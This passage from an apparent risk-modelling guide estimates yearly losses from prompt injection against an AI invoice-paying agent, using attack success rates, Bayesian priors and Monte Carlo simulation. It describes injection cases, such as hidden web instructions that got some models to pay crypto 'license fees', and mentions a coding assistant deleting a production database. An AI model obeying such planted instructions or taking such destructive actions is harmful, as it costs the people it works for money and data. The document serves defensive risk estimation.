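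The exposure rate, ASR and severity in a loss estimate must all describe the same kind of injection. If an analyst multiplied the 16 exposed runs a year by the 4.82% ASR for tool use in the Gray Swan competition and by the invoice agent's $200,000 severity, the estimated loss would be $77,000 a year, even with half of the takeovers caught. But the competition's attacks came from skilled people with a specific harmful goal, while most injections on the web ask for nonsense. The compliance tests used actual injections from the web. At a compliance rate of 3%, the agent would obey an injection about once every two years, usually resulting in a spoiled summary.

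The exposure rate also depends on how the agent reads pages. About 45% of the injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, so an agent that receives only a page's text would have roughly half the exposure rate of one that also receives the headers.

The formula assumes that the 20 pages are independent. If the agent read all 20 from a single site, and each site had the injection on either every page or none, it would still read an average of 16 injected pages a year, but they would be concentrated in about one run.

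### Agents with chosen sources and attackers with chosen targets

Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates on sites ranked beyond 100,000. Few agents read pages at random, and an agent that opens well-known sites should meet fewer injections than expected from the average rate.

Attackers can also make their pages easier for agents to find. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes two such sites that the security company Zscaler discovered. One posed as the download page for a Python library and used hidden keywords to rise in search results. Hidden instructions told AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Pages like this may be extremely rare across the web, but an agent that searches for a particular error message could find one near the top of its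 results. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payments of the amount the site requested.

An average is even less useful for an agent that always reads the same sources. Suppose many companies each have an agent that checks its own list of 50 websites on every run. At 11 injected hosts per million, about 1 company in 1,700 would have an injected site on its list. That company's agent could be exposed on every run and the others on none, so the average exposure rate of 0.06% would be wrong for all of them. The exposure could also last, because 66% of the injected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection then. A company with a fixed list would get a better estimate by searching those 50 sites than by using a web-wide rate.

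The invoice agent reads what people send it, so its exposure depends on who wants to defraud the company. One fraudster who learns that an AI agent pays the bills could send ten injections in an afternoon, as many as the company expects in a year. A web scan can't predict that, but the company can split its guess into parts that are easier to check:

exposure rate = share of invoices that are fraudulent × share of fraudulent invoices that contain an injection

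If 1 invoice in 500 is fraudulent and 1 in 20 of those contains an injection, the exposure rate is 1 in 10,000. The accounts staff may have a good idea of the fraud rate. The company could estimate the second number by searching last year's invoices for injection phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues did with web pages. Finding none in 100,000 invoices would put the 95% upper bound on the exposure rate at about 1 in 33,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 at the top of the company's interval. The bound would apply only to injections with recognizable wording and to last year's fraudsters, some of whom may not have known that such agents existed.

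### Incident records without a denominator

Collections of incidents and security advisories are easier to find than exposure rates. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarizes the 2026 report on agent security from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Among the projects in the report, the workflow tool n8n had the most advisories (57), followed by Claude Code (22) and AutoGPT (15).

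An advisory describes a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Products tend to have more advisories if they are popular, because more researchers examine them, or if their developers are conscientious about publishing what researchers find. Without knowing how many times each was run, we can't tell from advisory counts whether n8n is more dangerous to use than AutoGPT.

Incident records are better evidence of how attacks happen and what they can cost than of how often they happen. One case in the OWASP report is a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. People downloaded the malicious version nearly 47,000 times in three hours, so a single attack can affect many of an insurer's customers at once. The details of an incident also determine where it belongs in the loss equation. The LiteLLM attacker used a stolen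 publishing token, so the case doesn't count as an agent reading an injection. In another case, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database with no attacker involved, so it counts as a harmful error.

Even a worldwide count of agent runs would not be enough to calculate a rate, because

reported injection losses = runs × exposure rate × ASR × (1 − catch rate) × share of losses reported.

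Suppose there were 30 public reports of losses from injections in a year with 10 billion runs. If victims reported every loss, the rate would be 3 losses per billion runs, which is a lower bound. If they reported only 1% of losses, it would be 300 per billion. We can't calculate the exposure rate from either figure, because many attempts on well-defended agents could produce the same number of losses as a few attempts on poorly defended ones.

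### Attackers don't choose at random

The injection half of the loss equation resembles a common formula in security analysis, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Critics of such formulas object that attackers don't choose targets at random. A thief, for example, looks for a weak lock with something valuable behind it. Google notes that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. Multiplying the average threat, vulnerability and consequence gives the right expected loss only if the three are unrelated.

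The invoice agent shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a fraudster could steal $100,000 through 90% of its supplier accounts and $1.1 million through the other 10%, which belong to large suppliers. The average severity is still $200,000 and, with the company's other inputs unchanged, the expected loss is $5,000. If fraudsters impersonate only the large suppliers, the expected loss is $27,500. If they also use only the agent's one weak scenario, where attacks succeed 10% of the time, it is $550,000. The number of attempts, the average ASR across scenarios and the average severity across accounts are the same in all three cases.

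Attackers may also adapt to defenses. A Zscaler researcher suspected that the fake license fees were only $1 to $5 because such amounts don't trigger fraud alerts and fit within an agent's spending limit. A lower limit might therefore reduce the loss from each theft but make the thefts harder to catch.

These are good reasons to distrust a fixed exposure rate, but the analyst can still use probabilities. A probability can describe the company's uncertainty about what fraudsters will do, even if every fraudster plans carefully. Insurers can price burglary cover even though burglars choose their houses, because past claims reflect those choices. Prompt injection has little claims history, so the analyst has to model the attacker's choices or find a method that doesn't require modeling them.

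A company can avoid estimating the probability of an attack by calculating the expected loss given an attack. For the invoice agent, each exposed run costs 0.5% × 50% × $200,000 = $500 on average. A filter that halves the ASR would save $250 per exposed run. If it costs $10,000 a year, it would pay for itself at 40 exposed runs a year, so the company only has to judge whether it expects more or fewer than that. An insurer would still need a frequency to set a premium, and the $500 still depends on which attacker the company assumes.

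Another approach is to give each type of attacker its own range. These inputs are invented, with a catch rate of 50% throughout:

| Attacker | Exposed runs a year | ASR | Severity | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no financial aim, such as a supplier with an anti-AI notice in its emails | 1 to 100 | 1% | $200 | $1 to $100 |
| Fraudster using a copied template | 1 to 50 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $125 to $6,250 |
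| Fraudster who has practiced on the same product | 0.01 to 1 | 50% | $400,000 | $1,000 to $100,000 |

The practiced fraudster accounts for the fewest exposed runs and most of the possible loss. Searching old invoices would help estimate the rates in the first two rows, but it could hardly show whether practiced attacks happen once a year or once in a hundred years.

The exposure rate can also vary with what an attack is worth. Let the payoff be the amount a fraudster can expect from one attempt, which is $500 if he keeps everything the company loses. Then

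new exposure rate = old exposure rate × (new payoff / old payoff)^η,

where η measures how strongly fraudsters respond. Since the expected loss is the number of exposed runs times the payoff, it changes in proportion to the payoff raised to the power 1 + η. Suppose the company halves its ASR. If fraudsters don't react, η is 0 and the expected loss falls from $5,000 to $2,500. If half of the attempts go to other targets instead, η is 1 and the loss falls to $1,250. If fraudsters send twice as many attempts to make up for the lower success rate, η is −1 and the loss stays at $5,000. The sources above contain no estimate of η, so an analyst should try several values.

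The attacker's expected payoff also provides a check on the company's guess. If a fake invoice costs $20 to prepare and send and returns $500 on average, attacks would remain worthwhile until the ASR fell to 0.02%, so ten attempts a year seems low. Fraudsters may not yet know about the agent or may find the money hard to collect, but the company's catch rate may also be better than it thinks, or its exposure rate may be about to rise.

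## Justifying a rate for one particular deployment

The invoice company has two candidates for its attack success rate. Attackers in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that use tools, while the company's own testers succeeded in 0.5%. The competition tested other agents, and the company's rate rests on only three successes. To justify a rate, the company can start from the closest published measurement, adjust it for known differences, and give its own data more weight as it collects more.

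### From a published rate to a borrowed one

The model is the most important thing to match. If the invoice agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5, the closest published figure is that model's tool-use attack success rate of about 0.6%, from Dziemian and colleagues, rather than the pooled 4.82%. Half or double 0.6% would also be plausible, because successes cluster by scenario.

A transfer factor is a multiplier that adjusts a rate measured in one setting for use in another. The company lists the differences between the competition and its own deployment, and gives each one a factor and a 90% interval:

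| Difference | Factor | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1 | None | Same model |
| Attacks the user could notice also count | 4 | 2.7 to 6 | Only 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions came with an acceptable reply |
| Fraudster can't see the conversation or the exact tool call | 0.25 | 0.06 to 1 | Judgment |
| Fraudsters send finished texts, not drafts | 2 | 0.7 to 6 | Attempts that participants submitted for judging succeeded four times as often as all attempts |
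| Extended thinking is on | 0.85 | 0.6 to 1.3 | Kimi K2 fell to 30% of selected attacks with thinking and 35% without |
| Different tools and tasks | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | Judgment |
| Task length | 1 | None | One turn with several tool calls in both |
| Safeguards outside the model | 1 | None | None in either; clerks belong in the catch rate |

The central values multiply to 1.7. The interval needs a different calculation, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their upper limits at once. If r is a factor's upper limit divided by its central value, and the factors are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, then

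combined r = exp(√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …]).

This gives a transfer factor of 1.7 with a 90% interval from 0.23 to 12. The borrowed ASR is 1.0%, with an interval from 0.12% to 8.3% that includes the uncertainty in the 0.6%. Multiplying all the upper limits instead would give an impossible 110%.

The two rows about the fraudster's knowledge and texts account for about 70% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. These factors probably rise together, because a fraudster who has practiced on the same product knows more about it and sends better texts. If they were perfectly correlated, the interval would widen to about 0.07% to 16%.

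A company using a newer model would also need a factor for the model version, and that factor could be large. In the same reruns, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

A model's risk depends partly on the type of agent it runs in. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader) describes how the security company Snyk tests models in four types of agent. The personal-assistant tests, for example, include a bill with a planted line asking the agent to pay a new bank account. GPT 5.6 Terra's scores ranged from 91 as an HR agent to 152 as a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 where lower is safer. The scores also reflect the assumed impact of each attack, so their ratio can't be used as a transfer factor, but the difference is a reason not to treat the tools row as exactly 1.

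Permissions are better handled by removing the attack routes they block than by applying a factor to the rate. If the invoice agent can't edit bank details, an injection aimed at changing them will fail regardless of the model, but other routes may remain. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which a malicious customer emails a personal assistant agent to steal other customers' records. Cutting off the agent's command line from the network left the risk score at 9, or "very high", because the agent could still send the data by email or in an image link that the chat app loads automatically. Restricting email recipients and filtering outgoing links reduced the score to 3. These scores come from coarse expert ratings, so they help identify the remaining routes but can't supply a success rate.

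### Updating the borrowed rate with local tests

The company's own 600 attempts used the right model, tools and permissions. If the testers also wrote their injections as a fraudster would, without seeing the agent's instructions, the company can use the borrowed rate as a beta prior and add its own counts. The prior should be about as uncertain as the borrowed rate. Beta(0.5, 24.5) has a median of 0.9% and a 95th percentile of 7.6%, close to the borrowed rate's 1.0% and 8.3%. Its mean is 2% because a few high values pull up the average. Its two parameters sum to 25, so the prior counts as much as 25 of the company's own attempts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the competition, but they get this little weight because of the doubts about transfer.

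Because of clustering, the company's 3 successes in 600 attempts carry about as much information as 1 in 200. The updated estimate is (0.5 + 1)/(25 + 200) = 0.67%. The table shows how it changes with the weight of the published result, keeping the prior mean at 2%:

| Weight of published result | Estimated ASR | 95% interval | Expected injection loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 attempts | 0.50% | 0.01% to 1.8% | $5,000 |
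| 25 | 0.67% | 0.05% to 2.1% | $6,700 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.4% | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.75% | 1.1% to 2.6% | $17,500 |
| 12,000 | 1.98% | 1.7% to 2.2% | $19,800 |

With the full weight of 12,000, the company's own test hardly changes the estimate, and the interval is far too narrow for a rate taken from other agents.

Medical statisticians use a similar discount called a power prior. As described in *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026), the analyst raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power between 0, which ignores the data, and 1, which counts them as fully as current data. For counts, the analyst multiplies both successes and attempts by the power. A weight of 25 out of 12,000 corresponds to a power of about 0.002. The wrong power can bias the result, so the analyst should show results for several powers,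 as in the table.

Theory also gives a reason to put a small weight on the outside data. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), the amount worth borrowing levels off at d/(2D) observations, where d is the number of parameters and D measures the mismatch between the two sources. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the true rates are 2% and 0.5%, the limit is about 40 to 60 attempts. The paper also reports that discounting all the outside data works better than using a subset of the same effective size.

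In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prior weights from 0.5 to 32 on real results. They predicted AI systems' success rates on a new benchmark, using a prior from public evaluations and up to 31 results from that benchmark. A weight of 2 had the smallest error and 32 the largest. A prior mean of 50% did slightly better than means fitted to millions of public responses. They had already used the same data during development, so the ranking needs to be tested on new data.

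Their best weight doesn't carry over to rare events. A prior with a mean of 50% and a weight of 2 is Laplace's rule, which would double the invoice agent's ASR to about 1%. But a company with test results from several earlier agents could use the same method to choose its own weight. It would predict each agent's rate from the other agents' rates and a few local attempts, then choose the weight that gives the smallest prediction error.

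If the company's testers knew more than a fraudster would, or wrote less effective injections, the two attacker factors also apply to the company's own result. More tests by the same people won't reduce the uncertainty in those factors.

### Estimating from live use

Once the agent is working, the company can study real invoices. Counting reported errors is easiest, but the count is too low. Suppliers complain about missing payments much more readily than about double ones, so complaints can miss the most expensive errors.

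A random audit avoids this bias if the auditor works out the correct payment from the original documents. But at an error rate of 0.1%, an audit of 2,000 invoices finds only about two errors. The company can find more by reviewing a larger share of risky invoices, such as those from new suppliers, and weighting the results. Suppose 5% of invoices are risky:

| Group | Share of invoices | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
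|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5% | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% | 0.040% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 1,500 | 1 | 0.067% | 0.063% |

The overall rate is 0.103%. Dividing 13 errors by 3,000 reviews would give 0.43%, which is four times too high. The single error among ordinary invoices contributes more to the estimate than the other 12 errors combined, so it accounts for most of the uncertainty.

How much work this saves depends on how well staff can tell where errors occur. If the risky group contains 40% of all errors, an estimate from 3,000 reviews split optimally between the groups is as precise as one from about 3,700 random reviews. If it contains 90%, the equivalent is about 11,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar method for language model tests. The method learns which cases tend to fail and samples more of them, but keeps some samples from the original mix so that no single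 result gets an enormous weight. For the same reason, the company should always audit some ordinary invoices.

Two separate checks can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose clerks find 30 errors, a later comparison with bank statements finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The statement check found 12 of the clerks' 30, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all errors, there were 20/0.4 = 50. The two checks found 38 different errors between them, so another 12 are still undiscovered. This calculation, called capture–recapture, assumes that the checks are independent. If both tend to miss the same errors, as the human and automatic checks did in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the true total is higher than the estimate.

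Near misses, such as a wrong payment that a clerk stops in time, are more common than losses, but the log contains only the errors that clerks catch. If clerks catch 90% of harmful errors, a log of 90 near misses a year implies that they miss 10, for a loss of $20,000. If they catch only 45%, the same log implies 200 errors, 110 of them uncaught, and a loss of $220,000. A drop in near misses is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the clerks may have become less careful.

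The company expects only one takeover in 20 years at an ASR of 0.5%, and attackers try to hide successful injections, so live use can't provide a useful count of them. The company can instead plant test injections in the live system, for example in invoices from a fictitious supplier whose bank account it controls. These tests use the real instructions, tools and permissions, and also show whether a clerk notices the changed bank details. Ten tests a week would produce about three successes a year at an ASR of 0.5%. The tests' wording should vary, and the company must exclude them when it counts real exposure.

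All these results describe one version of the agent. A new model may resist different injections, and a new tool can allow attacks that earlier tests never covered. If the company later lets the agent edit supplier records, a thousand safe runs without that permission provide almost no evidence about how often the agent would misuse it. Results from the old version can still form a prior for the new one, at reduced weight. Vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the company should request a fixed version or rerun a standard set of tests every month.

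### Asking experts when data are missing

Some inputs, such as the exposure rate, may have no usable data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for getting estimates from experts, based on the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates separately. For each quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

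Asking for the confidence separately makes ranges from different people comparable. Suppose a fraud investigator expects 10 of next year's 100,000 invoices to contain an injection, with a range from 2 to 50 and 70% confidence. If the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval is 1.59 times as wide on that scale as the 70% interval. The investigator's 90% interval would then be about 0.8 to 130 invoices, close to the company's guess of 1 to 100.

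*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each estimated ten inputs, such as the number of attackers and the chance that a step in the attack would succeed, at five levels of AI capability. The team then simulated the total loss by repeatedly picking one expert at random and using that expert's values for every input, which preserves disagreements that averaging would hide.

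The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, but others were still confident. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. The group discussion is a chance to catch mistakes like this.

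Because the process takes experts weeks or months, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the human experts' estimates gave an increase in total risk over ten times as large. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another. They differed most from the human experts on quantities, which is where the invoice company most needs help, since it has to estimate the number of injections and the damage from each. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which group was more accurate.

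In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, or on one type of task within it, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other published results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Predicting the average of the other agents' success rates gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The calibration error, which compares average predictions with average results for groups of similar predictions, was 1.6 to 4.1 points.

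The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Discussion also made the panel look more certain than it was. In one experiment, it reduced the average difference between experts simulated by the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 points, but the difference between models stayed above 4 points. An analyst who uses such a panel should therefore run it on several models and keep the estimates made before discussion.

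A panel that predicts benchmark scores well may still estimate losses badly. An error of 5 percentage points is small for a benchmark score of 40%, but the same error would turn a true ASR of 0.5% into an estimate of 5.5% and raise the invoice company's expected injection loss from $5,000 to $55,000. The panel also had results from similar agents on the same benchmark, whereas the company has no list of injection losses at similar firms. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panel's estimates no longer followed the true scores on two of the three benchmarks. A benchmark's fixed tasks also don't reflect how fraudsters adapt. Lorenz and Fritz say their tests can't provide final proof for quantities nobody can observe.

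They also reran the ransomware study. Their panels again matched the human experts better on probabilities than on counts, but this time Claude Opus 4.1 tended to give higher counts when attackers had more capable AI, so an analyst can't fix the bias by always raising a model's estimates.

One disagreement came from an unclear question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question asked only how large the payment is when a victim pays. Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified this, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. The invoice company could cause the same confusion by asking for "the cost of an injection" without specifying that it means an injection nobody caught.

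### Writing the assumption down

A rate that passes through several adjustments is hard to check unless someone records them. The record should let another person recalculate the result and tell when it is out of date. This is the invoice company's record for its ASR:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Chance that one injection makes the invoice agent take the attacker's action |
| Value and interval | 0.67%; 95% interval 0.05% to 2.1% |
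| Source | Dziemian and colleagues, tool-use ASR of 0.6% for Claude Opus 4.5; company test, 3 successes in 600 attempts |
| Date | Published result, March 2026; company test, September 2026; record, October 7, 2026 |
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking; exact version, instructions and tool list attached |
| Denominator | Attempts, not scenarios or user sessions |
| Adjustments | Transfer factor 1.7 (90% interval 0.23 to 12); published result weighted as 25 attempts; company test reduced to 1 in 200 for clustering |
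| Excluded | Clerks' checks, which are in the catch rate |
| Least certain part | Effect of the attacker's knowledge, which is a judgment |
| Reviewer | Head of internal audit, who did not make the estimate |
| Revise when | The model, instructions, tools or permissions change; organizers publish new competition results; nine or more of a year's 520 planted injections succeed; or 12 months pass |

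The threshold of nine allows for chance variation. At an ASR of 0.67%, 520 independent attempts would produce 3.5 successes on average, and nine or more only about 1% of the time.

New competition results are a reason to review the estimate, because the published 0.6% rate can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizers held further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. A new round could replace that rate or provide a closer match to the invoice agent.

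The company should also check that the reviewer reads the record critically. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by changing 3 of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This was a small test of one person, but the company could easily copy it, for example by giving the reviewer a version of the record that lists the test result as 5%, the rate per scenario, but still has "attempts" as the denominator.

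## Carrying the uncertainty through to the loss estimate

The invoice company's record gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.67%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 2.1%. If the company entered only the 0.67% in the loss equation, the interval would have no effect on the result. A Monte Carlo simulation uses the whole interval by calculating the year's loss many times, each time with new random values for the uncertain inputs.

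The simulation has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the agent's true rates. Chance variation is the difference between one year's count of events and another's when the rates stay the same. Health economists call these second-order and first-order uncertainty, as in *Accounting for parameter uncertainty in the definition of parametric distributions*, and engineers call them epistemic and aleatory. A two-level simulation draws the rates first and the events second:

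1. Draw one harmful error rate, one exposure rate and one ASR from their distributions. These are the agent's rates for the whole year.
2. Draw the number of harmful errors in 100,000 runs at that error rate. Remove each error with a probability equal to the catch rate.
3. Draw the number of runs exposed to an injection, then the number of those in which the injection succeeds. Remove each success with a probability equal to the catch rate for injections.
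4. Give each remaining event a loss and add up the losses.
5. Record the total and return to step 1. Repeat this about 100,000 times.
6. Average the totals to get the expected annual loss. For the loss exceedance curve, calculate the share of simulated years in which the total exceeded each amount.

Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", and step 6 gives such a claim for any amount. The invoice agent's simulation uses these inputs:

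| Input | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful error rate | Beta(2.5, 1,998.5), from 2 errors in 2,000 runs and a Jeffreys prior | 0.125% |
| Exposure rate | Lognormal, with a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,750 |
| ASR | Beta(1.5, 223.5), from the company's record | 0.67% |
| Catch rates | Fixed at 90% for errors and 50% for injections | |
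| Severities | Fixed at $2,000 and $200,000 | |

A full model would also use distributions for the catch rates and severities. Fixing them here makes it easier to see how the three rates affect the loss estimate.

### One draw per year

The agent's mean error rate of 0.125% gives an expected 125 harmful errors a year. If the company knew this rate exactly, the standard deviation of the yearly count would be √125, or about 11. Parameter uncertainty adds a second term:

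variance of the year's errors ≈ runs × mean rate + runs² × variance of the rate

The beta distribution has a standard deviation of 0.079 percentage points, or 79 errors in 100,000 runs. The variance of the error count is therefore 125 + 79² ≈ 6,400, and its standard deviation is about 80. If the company knew the rate, it could expect between about 103 and 147 errors in 95% of years, but its uncertainty about the rate widens that range to about 20 to 320.

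The agent has one overall error rate, but a common mistake is to draw a new rate for each of its 100,000 runs. Each run then has an independent 0.125% chance of an error, and the standard deviation falls back to 11. The high and low draws cancel out, so the parameter uncertainty disappears even though the company has learned nothing. If the agent's actual rate is 0.3%, the company will have about 300 errors, and lower rates on other invoices won't offset them.

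The mistake matters more as the number of runs grows, because the variance from chance is proportional to that number and the variance from parameter uncertainty is proportional to its square. At 1,000 runs a year, chance contributes a standard deviation of 1.1 errors and parameter uncertainty contributes 0.8. At a million runs, chance contributes 35 and parameter uncertainty 790.

Environmental scientists have the same problem with time steps. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency on polluted sites, considers how much soil and dust children swallow in a year. A model can draw one value for the year or average twelve independent monthly draws. Averaging gives a narrower, less skewed distribution, so the estimates for the most exposed children can be wrong. A child who swallows a lot of soil in March probably does so in April too, and independent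 draws don't include this correlation.

Some differences between runs are real. For example, the agent may misread blurred scans more often than clean ones. Such differences belong in the second level, and the company can simulate blurred and clean invoices separately. But it still has to draw each group's error rate once a year.

For a forecast over several years, each simulation run should use the same error rate for as long as the company keeps the same agent. Drawing a new rate each year would treat a bad year as bad luck, with a better year probably to follow. The exposure rate is harder to classify because its wide interval reflects both uncertainty about what fraudsters do and real changes in their behavior. The distinction doesn't affect a one-year forecast, but a five-year forecast needs a separate distribution for each part.

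The six steps simulate one year for each set of rates, so the final curve mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* advises against mixing them, because nobody can then tell how much of the spread comes from ignorance. Its alternative uses two nested loops. The outer loop draws a set of rates, and the inner loop simulates many outcomes with those rates, so each set produces its own curve. With 1,000 outer draws and 5,000 inner draws for each, the model draws each variable 5 million times.

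Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, in *The mc2d package*, compare one-level and two-level simulations using a fictitious example of bacteria in ground beef. The one-level simulation produces an average risk of illness of about 5% for children who eat from a contaminated batch. The two-level simulation produces a median estimate of 4.6% for this average, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 7.9%.

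For the invoice agent, the outer loop would give a 90% interval of $5,700 to $55,300 a year for the expected error loss. A manager deciding whether to pay for more tests needs this interval. The single mixed curve is better for setting a budget or an insurance premium, because the company will go through next year only once, with one agent, and will bear the loss whether it comes from a high error rate or bad luck.

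### When uncertainty changes the mean

Uncertainty about an input doesn't by itself raise the expected loss. If the inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means:

mean of (exposure rate × ASR) = mean exposure rate × mean ASR

A spreadsheet with the mean of every input therefore gives the same expected loss as the simulation. Entering a median or a "most likely" value for a skewed input gives a different result. The company's guess of 1 in 10,000 for the exposure rate is a median, so the true rate is equally likely to be higher or lower. The rate could be ten times higher, which would add 90 exposed runs a year, while a rate ten times lower would remove only nine.

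For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the input's natural logarithm. If the 90% interval runs from the median divided by f to the median multiplied by f, then σ = ln(f)/1.645. For the exposure rate, f is 10, σ is 1.40 and the multiplier is about 2.7. The mean is therefore about 27 exposed runs a year, compared with a median of 10. At an ASR of 0.67%, using the mean instead of the median raises the expected injection loss from $6,700 to $17,800.

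The multiplier grows quickly with the width of the interval:

| 90% interval around the median | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 each way | 1.09 |
| Factor of 3 | 1.25 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.7 |
| Factor of 30 | 8.5 |
| Factor of 100 | 50 |

With very wide intervals, the mean depends mostly on values that nobody has thought about. In the invoice agent's distribution, about 40% of the mean comes from exposure rates above 1 in 1,000, which the company considers only 5% likely. The company chose that limit, but the lognormal curve determines how likely each higher rate is. If the company is sure that the rate can't exceed the limit and cuts off the distribution there, the multiplier falls to about 1.7. An analyst should show the company what the curve implies, for example a 1% chance of more than 260 exposed runs a year, and ask whether that is believable.

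The product rule fails if the inputs are related, for example because skilled fraudsters both send more injections and succeed more often. If both inputs are lognormal and their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the mean of their product is the product of their means times exp(ρσ₁σ₂). With a σ of 1.4 for exposure and about 1 for the ASR, a correlation of 0.5 would double the expected injection loss to about $36,000. To include the correlation in the simulation, the company would draw the two rates jointly in step 1.

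### The invoice agent's simulated losses

The expected annual loss is about $42,700, or 43 cents an invoice, compared with the original point estimate of $25,000. Of the increase, $11,100 comes from using the mean exposure rate instead of the median, $5,000 from the Jeffreys prior on the error rate, and $1,700 from the updated ASR.

The table compares the chance of a bad year under three methods. The first uses the original point estimates and simulates only the events. The second uses the new distributions but wrongly redraws the rates for every run.

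| | Point estimates | Rates redrawn for every run | Rates drawn once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $25,000 | $42,700 | $42,700 |
| Chance of a loss above $50,000 | 2.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% |
| Above $100,000 | 2.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Above $250,000 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Above $500,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Redrawing the rates for every run gives the right mean loss but the wrong distribution of losses. It understates the chance of a loss above $250,000, which usually takes at least two uncaught injections, by a factor of about four. It also slightly overstates the chance of a loss above $100,000, because it spreads the injections over many years instead of concentrating them in the years with high rates.

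For an insurer that pays only for losses above $250,000 a year, the expected payment is about $3,900 a year when the simulation draws the rates once a year, but only about $670 when it redraws them for every run. Parameter uncertainty therefore raises the expected loss for anyone whose share of the loss isn't proportional to the total.

Parameter uncertainty and chance also contribute differently to each type of loss. Uncertainty about the error rate accounts for about 83% of the variance in the number of uncaught errors. For uncaught injections, parameter uncertainty and chance each account for about half. Even if the company knew all its injection rates exactly, it still couldn't predict whether it would have a $200,000 loss next year.

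The simulation has its own sampling error. With 10,000 simulated years, the expected loss is accurate to within about 4%, but only about 40 of those years have a loss above $500,000, so the 0.4% in the last row could be off by 30% of its value. With 100,000 years, these margins shrink to about 1% and 10%. Anyone who mainly cares about the worst years should run at least that many.

Simulating more years can't fix a mistake in the model. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, divides the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The choice of a lognormal curve for the exposure rate is an example of model uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty concerns events the model leaves out, such as the rare failure in which the invoice agent overwrites the supplier list. At $50,000 a year, that failure would more than double the expected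 loss.

### Runs that go wrong together

After drawing the rates, the simulation treats runs as independent. Real runs share a model, tools and attackers, so one cause can affect thousands of them. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had several backup generators so that a single failure wouldn't cut the power. But the generators stood in the same place, and the same flood disabled them.

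Xu and colleagues represent a common cause with a simple switch. In most periods, each customer has an ordinary loss that is independent of the others. With probability q, a systemic event such as a faulty model update occurs, and every customer has a loss from a different distribution:

loss = (1 − Z) × ordinary loss + Z × systemic loss, where Z is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

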